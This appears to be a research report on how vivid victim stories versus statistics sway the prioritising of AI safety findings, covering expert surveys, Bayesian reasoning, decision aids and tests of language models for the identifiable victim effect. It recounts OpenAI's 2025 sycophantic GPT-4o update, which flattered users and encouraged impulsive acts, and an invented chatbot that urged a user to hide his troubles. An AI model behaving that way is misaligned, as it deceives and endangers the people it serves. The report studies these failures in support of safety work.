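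Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Concern rose slightly, but neither the rise nor the differences between readings were statistically significant. The experts rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One expert, asked what was implausible about the assigned reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

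These results fit the idea that experts resist vivid scenarios, but they are weak evidence for it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. Groups of that size would almost certainly be too small to detect an effect like the one Ward and colleagues found. The survey also had a response rate of about 10%, and experts with strong views may have been the most willing to answer.

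*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger shift after a Harvard talk on existential risk and the two-sided conversation that followed. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if nobody impedes its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Attendees had chosen to hear about the subject, and there was no comparison group. Those who already knew more about it changed their estimates less. If the same is true of safety staff, a catastrophe story may raise a finding's priority more with a politician or a new executive than with an analyst who scores such findings every week.

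### Public worries and an expert ranking

To judge whether people worry too much about consumer harms, we need an estimate of how serious each risk is. The most detailed one comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-based project that consulted 272 experts about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

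The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk would be between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also picked the three risks that concerned them most. The table lists the five risks they rated most severe.

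| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not among the five highest |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not among the five highest |

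The public has different priorities. In polls that the Seismic Foundation ran in five countries in 2025, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's studies were more worried about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviewed earlier research and reached a similar conclusion.

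The experts also took the public's concerns seriously, which makes the contrast less sharp. They rated false information among the five most severe risks, and gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent one. Someone who worries more about jobs than about killer robots is therefore not obviously misjudging the risks.

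The most useful comparison for the invented safety reports is between the expert panel's rankings of risks by severity and by concern. Both Daniel's case and the monitoring table would fall under "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI. The experts ranked this 20th of 24 risks by severity but eighth as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may give extra weight to risks prominent in their minds. The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, but picked their top concerns from all 24, including risks they might know mainly from the news.

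If that is the reason, even professionals rank a consumer harm higher when they go by general concern than when they estimate its severity using defined levels of harm. But Saeri and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the severity scale leaves out things the experts care about. An expert may also be concerned about overreliance because it is nearly certain to cause some harm, even if it is unlikely to kill a million people. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The five most severe risks are only 0.05 points apart, so a slight change in the ratings could reorder them.

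Vivid ideas of disaster may also have influenced the experts' severity estimates. Saeri and colleagues accept that some biases may have inflated the estimates. The wording of the question also seems to matter a great deal. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which researchers described their worries in their own words, and only 3% were most worried about existential risk. A list that includes dangerous capabilities and a scale that defines a catastrophe will remind people of possibilities they don't think of when answering unprompted. The two surveys also ask about different things, since a $100 billion loss would be a catastrophe on the MIT scale but far from existential.

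### From concern to staff days

Unlike a safety team's staff days, concern is not a fixed amount to be divided among risks. A person can become more worried about chatbots without becoming less worried about weapons, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest this is roughly what happens.

Suppose a team divides 60 staff days among a consumer harm, a catastrophic risk and a diffuse harm in proportion to its concern about each. It rates its concern about each at 6 out of 10, so each gets 20 days. Then a moving story raises its concern about the consumer harm to 8.

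| | Before the story | After the story | After the story, with 20 days reserved for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer harm | 20 days | 24 days | 22.9 days |
| Catastrophic risk | 20 days | 18 days | 20 days |
| Diffuse harm | 20 days | 18 days | 17.1 days |

A survey taken after the story would show that nobody had become less concerned about catastrophic risk, even though work on that risk had lost a tenth of its staff time. The same arithmetic applies to the first of Hoes and Gilardi's studies. Existential-risk headlines raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 and the rating for existential harms by 0.28. A team that divided its time in proportion to those ratings would move some of it away from immediate harms, despite being more worried about them.

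The last column shows what may happen at a company with separate rules for escalating the precursors of a catastrophe. If those rules guarantee the catastrophic risk its 20 days, any extra time for the consumer harm must come from the diffuse harm, which then gets less time than it would without the rules. In a large company, Daniel's case is therefore more likely to displace the monitoring table than to displace a report about biological weapons.

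A chatbot death might also lead a company to increase its budget and hire more people, which could help with every type of finding. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar effect in politics. They argue that anger over chatbot suicides could lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with catastrophic risks. They concede that the effort could instead stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do little about those risks.

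*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An experimenter could begin to test this by asking participants to divide 60 staff days instead of rating their concern.

### Harms with neither a victim nor a disaster

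Vivid storytelling seems most likely to disadvantage diffuse harms, because they give a writer neither an individual victim like Daniel nor a dramatic event like a nerve-agent attack. The message tests partly support this. Inequality, the most diffuse of the six themes, was among those that people tended to reject.

Yet jobs came first, and job losses from AI would also be spread over millions of people. The MIT experts treated inequality and unemployment as a single risk, but in the Seismic test the two ranked near opposite ends. This is probably because readers can picture losing their own job more easily than a less equal society. A widespread harm can still hold people's attention if they see themselves among the victims. That attention may not lead to action, though. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

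Experts seem less likely to overlook diffuse harms, at least when someone gives them a list. Concentration of power was their second most common concern, even though it has no single victim and no obvious disaster scene.

Stories can also help people notice diffuse harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants named harms that a medical AI system might cause, and the researchers sorted the answers into 17 types. Without a story, 79% of the answers fell into three types: damage to health, loss of a service and breaches of privacy. People who read a story gave more varied answers, and those who also discussed it gave the most varied ones. Only this last group named political and civic harms.

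The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of answers naming each type of harm. *H* is zero if everyone names the same type and rises as the answers spread out. It was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 with a story and 3.70 with a story and discussion. These values are equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types (2 to the power of *H*). Discussion accounted for more of the increase than the story alone, and people can name a harm without giving it priority. But the result goes against the assumption that stories always narrow people's attention to the most obvious victim.

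Those stories were speculative, so their writers could choose events that brought out a social harm. A safety report's author has less freedom. A truthful account of a typical user in the monitoring table would be dull, so to hold a reader's attention the author would have to pick someone much worse off. The finding would then read like the same kind of case as Daniel's.

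## When does a story deserve extra weight?

Suppose the chatbot company had tested its safeguards only in short conversations and had never seen them fail. The safety team would learn more from Daniel's transcript, in which the safeguards fail after forty messages, than from another month of good test results. Dropping other work to investigate would be a sensible response to that evidence, and a rule of discounting vivid reports would hinder it.

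### What one case can prove

Bayes' rule shows how far a single case should change the team's mind. Say the team starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the safeguards break down in long conversations. It then checks Daniel's transcript against the company's own logs and finds that they match. If the flaw exists, the team would have a 40% chance of receiving a case this well documented within the year. If the flaw doesn't exist, such a case could come only from a forgery or a logging error, and the team puts that at 0.2%. These figures are invented, like the others for Daniel. The probability that the flaw is real becomes

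$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.002} \approx 0.96$$

The first case raised the team's estimate from 10% to 96%. If an equally good second case arrives the following week, it should raise the estimate by only about four points, to just below 100%. A team that became as alarmed by the second case as by the first would be overreacting.

The same case is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that the flaw affects 20 users or 2,000, and that one affected family in ten would write in. The chance of getting at least one letter is 88% if 20 users are affected and nearly 100% if 2,000 are. Getting a letter therefore raises the probability that 2,000 are affected only from 50% to 53%. In the benchmark for priority, a well-documented case should change the probability that the finding is real and leave the estimate of how many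 people are affected roughly unchanged.

A case can also legitimately change how long the work takes. If an engineer can see from the transcript where the safeguard fails, and the work takes five days instead of ten, Daniel's score doubles from 90 to 180 and his case goes ahead of the monitoring table.

In *Stories in Action*, Walsh, Vaida and colleagues (2023) make a broader argument of this kind for using stories in government. A story links events by cause, so people can take a general lesson from it and use it elsewhere. In one of their examples, Hannah wants to start a dog-walking business, finds the registration form daunting and then discovers that she can manage it. Readers can learn from this how to register a company whether or not Hannah exists. An invented Daniel would be far less useful to a safety team, because at most his story would suggest something to test. If someone had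 forged the transcript, the team's estimate should fall back to 10%, though Musolff and colleagues found that a story still has some influence on people after a correction.

### Which cases reach the team

The weak point in the calculation is the 0.2%, which assumes that a harmless product would almost never generate a case like Daniel's. That assumption is false for much of what his mother describes. The essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* points out that a large enough population will always produce enough freak events to fill the news with nothing else. If one user in 100,000 enters hospital each month after weeks of late-night chatbot use, for reasons unconnected with the chatbot, a company with a million users should expect ten such stories a month, and receiving one of them is no evidence of a flaw.

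In eleven of thirty sessions, the company's chatbot urged Daniel to hide his troubles, so the team has strong evidence that the safeguard fails. The evidence that this failure put Daniel in hospital is weak, because his bad month could be a coincidence. A well-told story can connect the two claims so smoothly that a reader may not notice that the second has weaker support.

People who tell stories also choose which ones to tell. *Communicating with Anecdotes* models an informed speaker who picks one anecdote from a set to pass on to a listener. A speaker who wants to persuade may choose a case that is extreme but factually correct, so checking the facts won't reveal that it is unrepresentative. In the model, when extreme cases are common enough, the listener may do better with a poorly informed speaker who shares her aims than with an expert who doesn't, because the expert has more extreme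 cases to pick from. A safety team might apply this to a campaign group that has collected hundreds of complaints and forwards the worst one.

Some people have a case but no way to tell it, and others are heard late, as Juliana Peralta's parents were. Suppose a flaw harms 200 users in each of two countries. In the first, one family in ten writes to the company. In the second, where the company's form isn't available in the local language, only one in 500 does. The company can expect 20 letters from the first country and probably none from the second. Giving extra weight to stories would therefore favor families who can fill in the form.

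### Winning consent with an anecdote

In *Anecdotes or Statistics?*, Bardhi and Bobkova (2026) show that an advocate can do better with an anecdote than a statistic even when the audience reasons correctly. The usual explanation for why advocates like anecdotes is that audiences are bad at statistics. In the paper's model, an advocate wants a diverse and sceptical public to accept a policy and can present either an overall statistic or one person's experience. People with similar backgrounds tend to be affected in similar ways.

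Two effects compete. Everyone responds more strongly to a statistic than to one person's experience, which Bardhi and Bobkova call the umbrella effect. But individual experiences vary more than averages do, so one person's experience is more likely than the average to be very good. This wild-card effect matters to an advocate who needs unusually good news to overcome people's doubts.

In an invented example, a town has five groups of equal size, and everyone expects a policy to leave them one point worse off on some scale. Individual results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The correlation between two people's results is 0.9 if they belong to the same group and 0.1 if they don't. People update their expectations correctly and support the policy if they come to expect a gain.

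| Evidence | Chance of winning over one chosen group | Chance of winning over all five |
|---|---|---|
| One group member's experience | 29% | Almost zero |
| The average for the whole town | 16% | 16% |
| The average for the chosen group | 30% | Almost zero |

If the advocate needs everyone's consent, only the overall average has a realistic chance of winning it. If one group's consent is enough, a story about a member of that group does nearly twice as well as the overall average, and the group's own average does slightly better than the story. Bardhi and Bobkova similarly find, in a more general form, that an advocate who can choose how many people to average over should use a "local statistic". This covers somewhat more people than those whose consent is needed, and it covers fewer as that group gets smaller, until it is almost an anecdote.

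This means the audience isn't being irrational, but the model describes what helps the advocate, and a triager needs to know the total harm. In the town, the overall average would be enough to work that out, while one person's experience would remove only about a quarter of the uncertainty, measured as variance. Daniel's mother may be right to send a single case to one executive who has a teenager of his own. The team ranking the queue should still ask her, or its own analysts, how the other users are doing.

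### Harms that nobody has listed

People can't triage a harm that nobody has thought of, and a story may help them think of it. The evidence for this from AI comes from *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (October 2025), in which people named a wider variety of harms after reading stories, and the widest variety when they also took part in a discussion.

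The experiment had 45 participants, randomly assigned to three groups of 15. Each participant had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of an AI health product. Two of the groups first encountered one hopeful and one harmful story about a product such as an app that infers stress from a video of someone's face, or a microphone that constantly monitors people with dementia. The three groups named similar numbers of harms (62, 69 and 68), but these fell into 7, 10 and 17 types, so the extra variety didn't come from people simply writing more.

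The result is fragile, though. The seven types that appeared only in the discussion group account for 15 answers in total, and three of them, including political and civic harms, rest on one answer each. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If they had judged a few answers differently, several types might have disappeared.

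The groups also differed in ways other than the stories. Participants who got stories had a longer tutorial, with about five extra slides on using stories to think about harms, and longer sessions. In the discussion group, AI characters playing experts talked about the product, so participants may have repeated harms that the characters mentioned. The researchers report that all the differences were highly significant, but their *t* statistics run as high as 686, which is implausible with 45 people and suggests that the analysis treated thousands of random resamples as independent data.

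Most participants had technical backgrounds, as many triagers do, but the study didn't measure how likely or serious the harms they named were. Its list of harm types also has no category for catastrophes. At best, it supports using stories when a team is working out what could go wrong. The team still has to estimate the size of each harm in some other way.

### When the measurements look good

Statistics can measure the wrong thing, even though they seem safer than anyone's impressions because they cover many cases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of one such failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

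Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behavior, had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone, and it chose to launch. Within two days it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

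The trial measured whether users approved of the model's answers, and sycophancy is a way of getting approval. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured approval more precisely, but it would also have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. None of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tested for sycophancy.

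OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch based on qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good. By that standard, a triager who reads Daniel's transcript and sees nothing unusual on the dashboard should ask whether the dashboard could have detected what happened to him.

However, the testers had an expert's sense that something was wrong, not a story about a victim. Some were more concerned about tone and style than about anything they would have called sycophancy. The episode supports paying attention to informed judgement, which is different from giving weight to moving accounts. It is also one case, and we know about it because the testers turned out to be right.

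False alarms get less publicity than warnings that prove correct. The AI newsletter Interconnects observes that models which feel odd are common during development and hard to diagnose, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. Suppose one candidate model in ten has a serious fault that the metrics miss, and testers feel uneasy enough to warn about 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. About 23% of the models they warn about would then be faulty, compared with about 3% of the rest. A warning would easily justify a few days of investigation, but it may not be enough to cancel a launch.

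### Do people already in danger have a stronger claim?

These arguments all base priority on estimated harm. Some philosophers instead defend favoring identified victims on the grounds that people already in grave danger may have a stronger claim to help, even when two options would prevent the same expected harm. In medicine, the "rule of rescue" holds that doctors should save identified people whose lives are in imminent danger. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) says that such preferences result in a society that reacts to harm instead of preventing it.

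In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) recounts a dispute over HIV spending in Africa. Brock and Wikler argued for putting limited funds into prevention, which would save more lives than treatment, because statistical lives are "just as real as identified lives saved". Frick replied that people who are already sick have a moral claim to priority, even if fewer people survive overall as a result.

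Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, gives a precise version of the case for rescue. A trapped miner will die without help. For the cost of a rescue, the owners could instead make the mine safer and cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Either choice saves about one life on average. Stefánsson argues that an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more when the chance is low, much as a pair of shoes matters more to someone who has none.

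One simple curve with this property, chosen here for illustration, gives a survival chance of *p* a moral value of √*p*. Rescuing the trapped miner takes him from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. If the safety work takes each of the others from 90% to 91%, it adds about 0.005 per miner, or 0.53 in total, so the rescue has the higher value. But the principle can favor the option that saves fewer lives on average. The rescue would still have the higher value if the safety work covered as many as 190 miners, even though that work would save nearly two lives on average.

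Żuradzki finds the main defences of the preference for saving an identified person over an unknown one unconvincing, including one that appeals to how risks are distributed. In Żuradzki's example, five women are in danger, and without help Alice and one of the other four will die. You can save either Alice or the unknown woman. One woman lives and one dies whichever you choose, so it is hard to see what would justify choosing Alice.

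One answer comes from contractualism, the view that an act is right if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Before you act, Alice faces certain death while each of the others faces a one-in-four chance, so Alice seems to have the strongest complaint. But if you compare what will actually happen to people, you are weighing one death against another, and the complaints are equal. Philosophers disagree about which comparison counts. *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (2015) concludes that contractualism can't justify the rule of rescue and that solidarity is a more promising basis, though it has limited relevance to allocating healthcare. Norman Daniels writes in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* that he at first saw no moral force in the preference for identified victims, but arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people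 can disagree.

Even if a safety team leaves this unresolved, the argument gives little support to storytelling. Stefánsson's argument depends on the miner being at high risk now, not on his name, his photograph or his mother's letter. In the invented example, the people at high risk are the 200 users in conversations like Daniel's, and the company can find them in its logs. If they have a special claim, it is just as strong when an engineer describes them in a memo, and a story about one of the million mildly affected users would not give her the same claim. Stefánsson also allows that people who favour identified victims may often do so because they reason badly about statistics.

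Statistical victims also become identifiable people once an accident happens. If the mine's owners spend the money on the rescue, they should expect another miner to be trapped later. Similarly, a company that always puts the current case first could spend every year helping users affected by a fault and never have time to fix it.

### Catastrophes that have no case

Each of these arguments favors harms that have already happened. A disaster that hasn't occurred has no transcript for a company to check, and nobody is trapped in it yet. If the team raises the score of any finding with a documented victim by half, it puts every catastrophic risk at a disadvantage, however good the evidence.

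In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched in January 1986. Six months earlier, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo that rubber seals in the booster rockets could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the eve of the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. The seals failed and seven people died, so anyone waiting for a real case before acting had waited too long. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

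If a team investigates a harm to 200 people whenever it is at least 10% likely to be real, its threshold is 20 expected victims. An equally grave harm to two million people reaches that threshold at a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Price relies on the expertise of the people giving the warning to answer the objection that anyone could command attention by describing a large enough disaster. He notes that the probabilities experts have suggested for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The principle also sets a standard only for taking a risk seriously, and the standard for handling that risk before others is higher.

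An invented story about a victim is weak evidence. A skilled writer can produce a gripping account of an AI-designed plague whether or not such a plague is possible, so by Bayes' rule the account should hardly change the team's estimate. A test can change the estimate a great deal, and nobody has to be hurt first. If a model under evaluation gets past a specialist obstacle that had stopped earlier models, the record of that session proves that the failure is possible and shows how it happens. Daniel's transcript was valuable for the same reason.

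## Which procedures reduce the pull of a story?

A company could keep stories out of its triage queue, but then it would lose evidence like the transcript that shows where Daniel's safeguard failed. Teaching staff about the identifiable victim effect doesn't look like a good alternative, since a similar lesson mainly made donors give less to Rokia. Researchers have had more success with aids that change how people compare findings as they decide. Most of that research comes from government and accounting rather than AI, and the most detailed experiment didn't involve stories.

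### Helping officials respond to large numbers

For *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, Toma and Bell (2024) asked 191 US federal officials how much various government programmes were worth. Their 2022 draft describes the experiment in full. The officials held high-ranking posts at 22 agencies, and their work involved producing or using evidence about programmes. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For each programme, they chose the highest cost at which they would still support funding it. The options ranged from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

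Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether its reported result mattered in itself (joining a health group) or was only a step towards one that did (clicking on an advertisement for the group). Multiplying these features gave each programme's impact in person-years. The best version of a programme had up to 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

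The experiment measured elasticity, which is how strongly one quantity responds to proportional changes in another. If *I* is a programme's impact and *V* is the value an official puts on it, then

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{I_2}{I_1}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

where *ε* is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the impact gets ten times the value. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, with a 90% margin of error from 0.21 to 0.45 according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*. At 0.33, doubling a programme's impact raises its value by only about 26%.

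In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, officials responded most to how long the effects lasted (an elasticity of 0.58) and much less to the number of people reached (0.24). The paper gives the example of a vaccination programme that could reach 100,000 people instead of 1,000. At an elasticity of 0.24, an official would value the larger programme only three times as highly.

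Toma and Bell tested two aids. One put two versions of a programme side by side on screen. The other, an "impact calculator", showed the annual cost per person helped next to each possible total cost. The calculator used only figures the officials already had.

| | Elasticity | Increase in value when impact rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 4.6 times |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | 11 times |
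| Side by side | 0.59 | 15 times |

Both aids worked mostly by lowering the values that officials put on weak programmes, and hardly changed the values they put on the strongest ones. In safety triage, similar aids might be better at identifying findings that deserve less time than at making large, dull ones feel urgent.

The aids helped only while they were on the screen. Officials who had used one were no more sensitive to impact when they later judged programmes without it. Toma and Bell therefore recommend building aids into the documents that decision-makers read, rather than using the aids for training.

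Low elasticity appears to be a mistake rather than a real preference, such as valuing the launch of a new programme whatever its size. When Toma and Bell asked 250 members of the public how much valuations should rise if a programme's impact rose tenfold, the typical answer was tenfold. The same participants predicted that other people's valuations would rise about ninefold. In a separate sample of 500 Americans, the elasticity was 0.21, which implies a rise of only about 1.6 times. People evidently don't expect to be this insensitive to scale, so a triage team is unlikely to notice the problem by reflecting on its own judgement. Using both aids together raised the elasticity in the American sample to about 0.60.

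In the example of the two invented reports, the choice of aid could change which one goes first. Before dividing by staff days, the benchmark gives Daniel's case 900 units of preventable harm and the monitoring table 3,000. The monitoring finding takes twice as many staff days, so the team has to value it more than twice as highly to put it first. Without an aid, at an elasticity of 0.33, the team would value it 1.5 times as highly. The figure would be 1.9 with the calculator and just over 2.0 with the side-by-side display. Of the three, only the side-by-side display would put the monitoring table first, and the margin is so thin that a slight effect from the story could reverse the order.

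This calculation goes beyond what the experiment tested. The experiment was about scope insensitivity and presented no moving stories alongside the numbers. Each side-by-side pair also showed two versions of the same programme, which are much easier to compare than a hospital admission and a change in a monitoring measure. Even so, officials could tell the best version from a weaker one but were worse at telling the weaker ones apart.

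The elasticities may not carry over to real decisions either. Only 13% of the officials invited took part, and according to the World Bank article, agencies' own evidence staff helped recruit many of them, so the sample may have been unusually attentive to impact. On the other hand, participants gave first impressions of imaginary programmes, whereas a real funding decision can take months and involve colleagues.

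An aid can also make people more confident in bad inputs. After the experiment, 46% of officials said the calculator had made them more certain of their answers and 13% said less certain. If a safety team guesses the harm per person wrongly, a calculator will still turn that guess into a precise-looking priority score. Toma and Bell warn that people put more weight on whatever an aid makes easy to evaluate, which may not be what matters most.

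### Accountants and anecdotes

Accounting researchers have tested ways to reduce an anecdote's influence without removing it. In *Stories vs Statistics*, Wainberg (2018) asked managers and other people with significant business experience to choose a long-term investment using both statistics and an anecdote. They ignored the statistics or gave them too little weight, and so made worse decisions. An aid that prompted them to approach the decision scientifically reduced the bias.

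In an earlier working paper, Wainberg, Kida and Smith (2010) found the same bias in managerial accounting and auditing when an anecdote contradicted stronger statistical evidence. They tested two aids, the scientific approach and one that prompted counterarguments, and found that both could reduce the anecdote's influence.

The wording of such a prompt probably matters. In the Danish experiments described earlier, politicians' prior attitudes influenced them more when they had to write an argument for their own answer. If the prompt asked for a counterargument instead, an analyst who wanted to put Daniel's case first would have to write down the best reason for putting it lower, such as the chance that his illness had another cause.

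The task in a related experiment was closer to sorting a queue of complaints. Inspectors check a sample of an audit firm's work and publish a list of the deficiencies they find. In *The impact of anecdotal data in regulatory audit firm inspection reports*, Wainberg, Kida and colleagues (2013) asked managers and other professionals to play a member of a company's audit committee and evaluate two audit firms. The researchers varied how many deficiencies each report listed and how many audits the inspectors had examined. Participants focused on the number of deficiencies and paid too little attention to the number of audits. Judged this way, a firm with six deficiencies in 60 audits looks worse than one with four in 10, although the second firm's rate is four times as high.

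In *An Investigation into PCAOB Reporting Deficiencies*, Wainberg (2010) found that printing the number of audits next to a list of deficiencies didn't stop readers from focusing on the deficiencies. (The PCAOB is the US regulator that inspects audit firms.) Two simple decision aids did help readers take the statistics into account.

A safety team could make the same mistake with complaints. Suppose one chatbot has generated 12 complaints from 3 million users and another has generated five from 100,000. The first has more stories attached to it, but the second has a higher complaint rate, at 50 per million users compared with four. Adding the user numbers to the reports might not be enough to make a busy reader notice the difference in rates. The form could calculate the rates, much as the impact calculator did for officials.

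Graphs may help as well. Roy-Stang and Davies describe an experiment by Roy and Lerch in which showing probabilities as graphs reduced base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. In another experiment they describe, by Hayes and colleagues, people judged probabilities more accurately when they could draw samples from a distribution and had an explanation of what causes false alarms. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest adapting these methods for AI policy and safety training, but they don't test them there. A triager trying to decide whether the rise in emotional dependence is real could similarly check how often the labelling software has produced a rise of that size when nothing had changed.

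### Do AI models sort more evenly?

A company that receives thousands of reports a day may want an AI model to sort them first. A model can apply the same instructions to every report, but it has learned from human writing, including many charity appeals about individual children, so it may also be swayed by a vivid story.

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 language models from nine developers on the identifiable victim effect, using ten experiments and 51,955 trials. The basic experiment, adapted from the Rokia study, gave each model an imaginary $5 that it could donate in whole dollars. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims (*d* = 0.22). This effect is about twice Lee and Feeley's average for people, and the corrected human estimate is close to zero.

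The overall figure comes from 3,726 of the 51,955 trials. Many of those 3,726 were repeated runs of the same model, so they are not independent in the way that separate donors would be. The average also hides very large differences between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
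| LLaMA 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base version | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Some of these effects look larger than they are because *d* depends on the spread of the answers. A model that nearly always gives the same amount can have a sizeable *d* from a tiny difference. Claude Opus 4.6 has a *d* of −0.30 from a difference of five cents, which was not statistically significant.

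Raiyan attributes the largest effects to instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that only predicts text into one that follows requests and gives answers people like. The two versions of LLaMA 3 70B fit that explanation, though they may differ in other ways. A smaller pair of LLaMA models can't confirm it or rule it out, because the tuned one always donated the maximum and the base one often failed to answer in the required format. Raiyan also describes the reversed effect as typical of models built for reasoning and of some leading general models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, another leading model, strongly favoured the identified child (*d* = 1.00), and GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant effect, although the larger version showed one of the strongest. So a company would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

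### Instructions that change a model's ranking

Asking models to reason step by step widened the gap in Raiyan's experiment, though people often do this hoping for a more careful answer. The table shows the average donations under four sets of instructions.

| What the model had to reason about | Identified child | Statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to reason | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
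| The situation, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| What the victims feel and endure | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning increased only the donations to the identified child. Raiyan suggests that the model writes sympathetic reasons that each reinforce the next, but has not checked this against the reasoning text. The utilitarian instruction, to consider lives saved and total welfare, removed the average gap between the child and the statistical victims, mainly by raising donations to the victims. Some models could still favour the child and others the statistical victims, because opposite gaps cancel out in an average.

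The utilitarian wording resembles the benchmark in this report's invented queue and makes the same moral assumption. A company that believes grave harm to one person deserves extra weight would need to say so in the instruction, or the model might rank Daniel's case lower than the company intends.

Telling models about the identifiable victim effect widened the gap between donations to an identified child and donations to statistical victims from $0.36 to $0.54. Donations to the child stayed the same, while those to statistical victims fell. Raiyan likens this to the result in people, but in people the gap narrowed.

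Side-by-side comparison helped the federal officials, but the result for models was less encouraging. Raiyan reports that it halved the effect, from a *d* of 0.14 to 0.07. However, the second figure compares the average donation to the identified child when presented alone with the average in the combined condition, so it doesn't measure how models treated the two causes when they saw both. When the models had to split $5 between them, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the general fund, and kept the rest. That $1.19 gap is much larger than the $0.16 gap when models saw the causes separately. A small sum may seem more useful to one girl than to millions of people, which could explain part of the difference, but the result is no reason to assume that showing a model both reports will make its ranking fairer.

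*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested a different bias, the virtuous victim effect, which is the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has suffered harm. The models generally showed at least as much of this bias as people did. On a nine-point scale of moral character, DeepSeek V3.1 rated victims 0.5 points higher than non-victims, about the same difference as for people, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 1.9 points higher. The same Gemini model treated both kinds of victim identically in Raiyan's experiment, where it always donated the full $5. A model can therefore look impartial in one test because the scale leaves it no room to show a preference.

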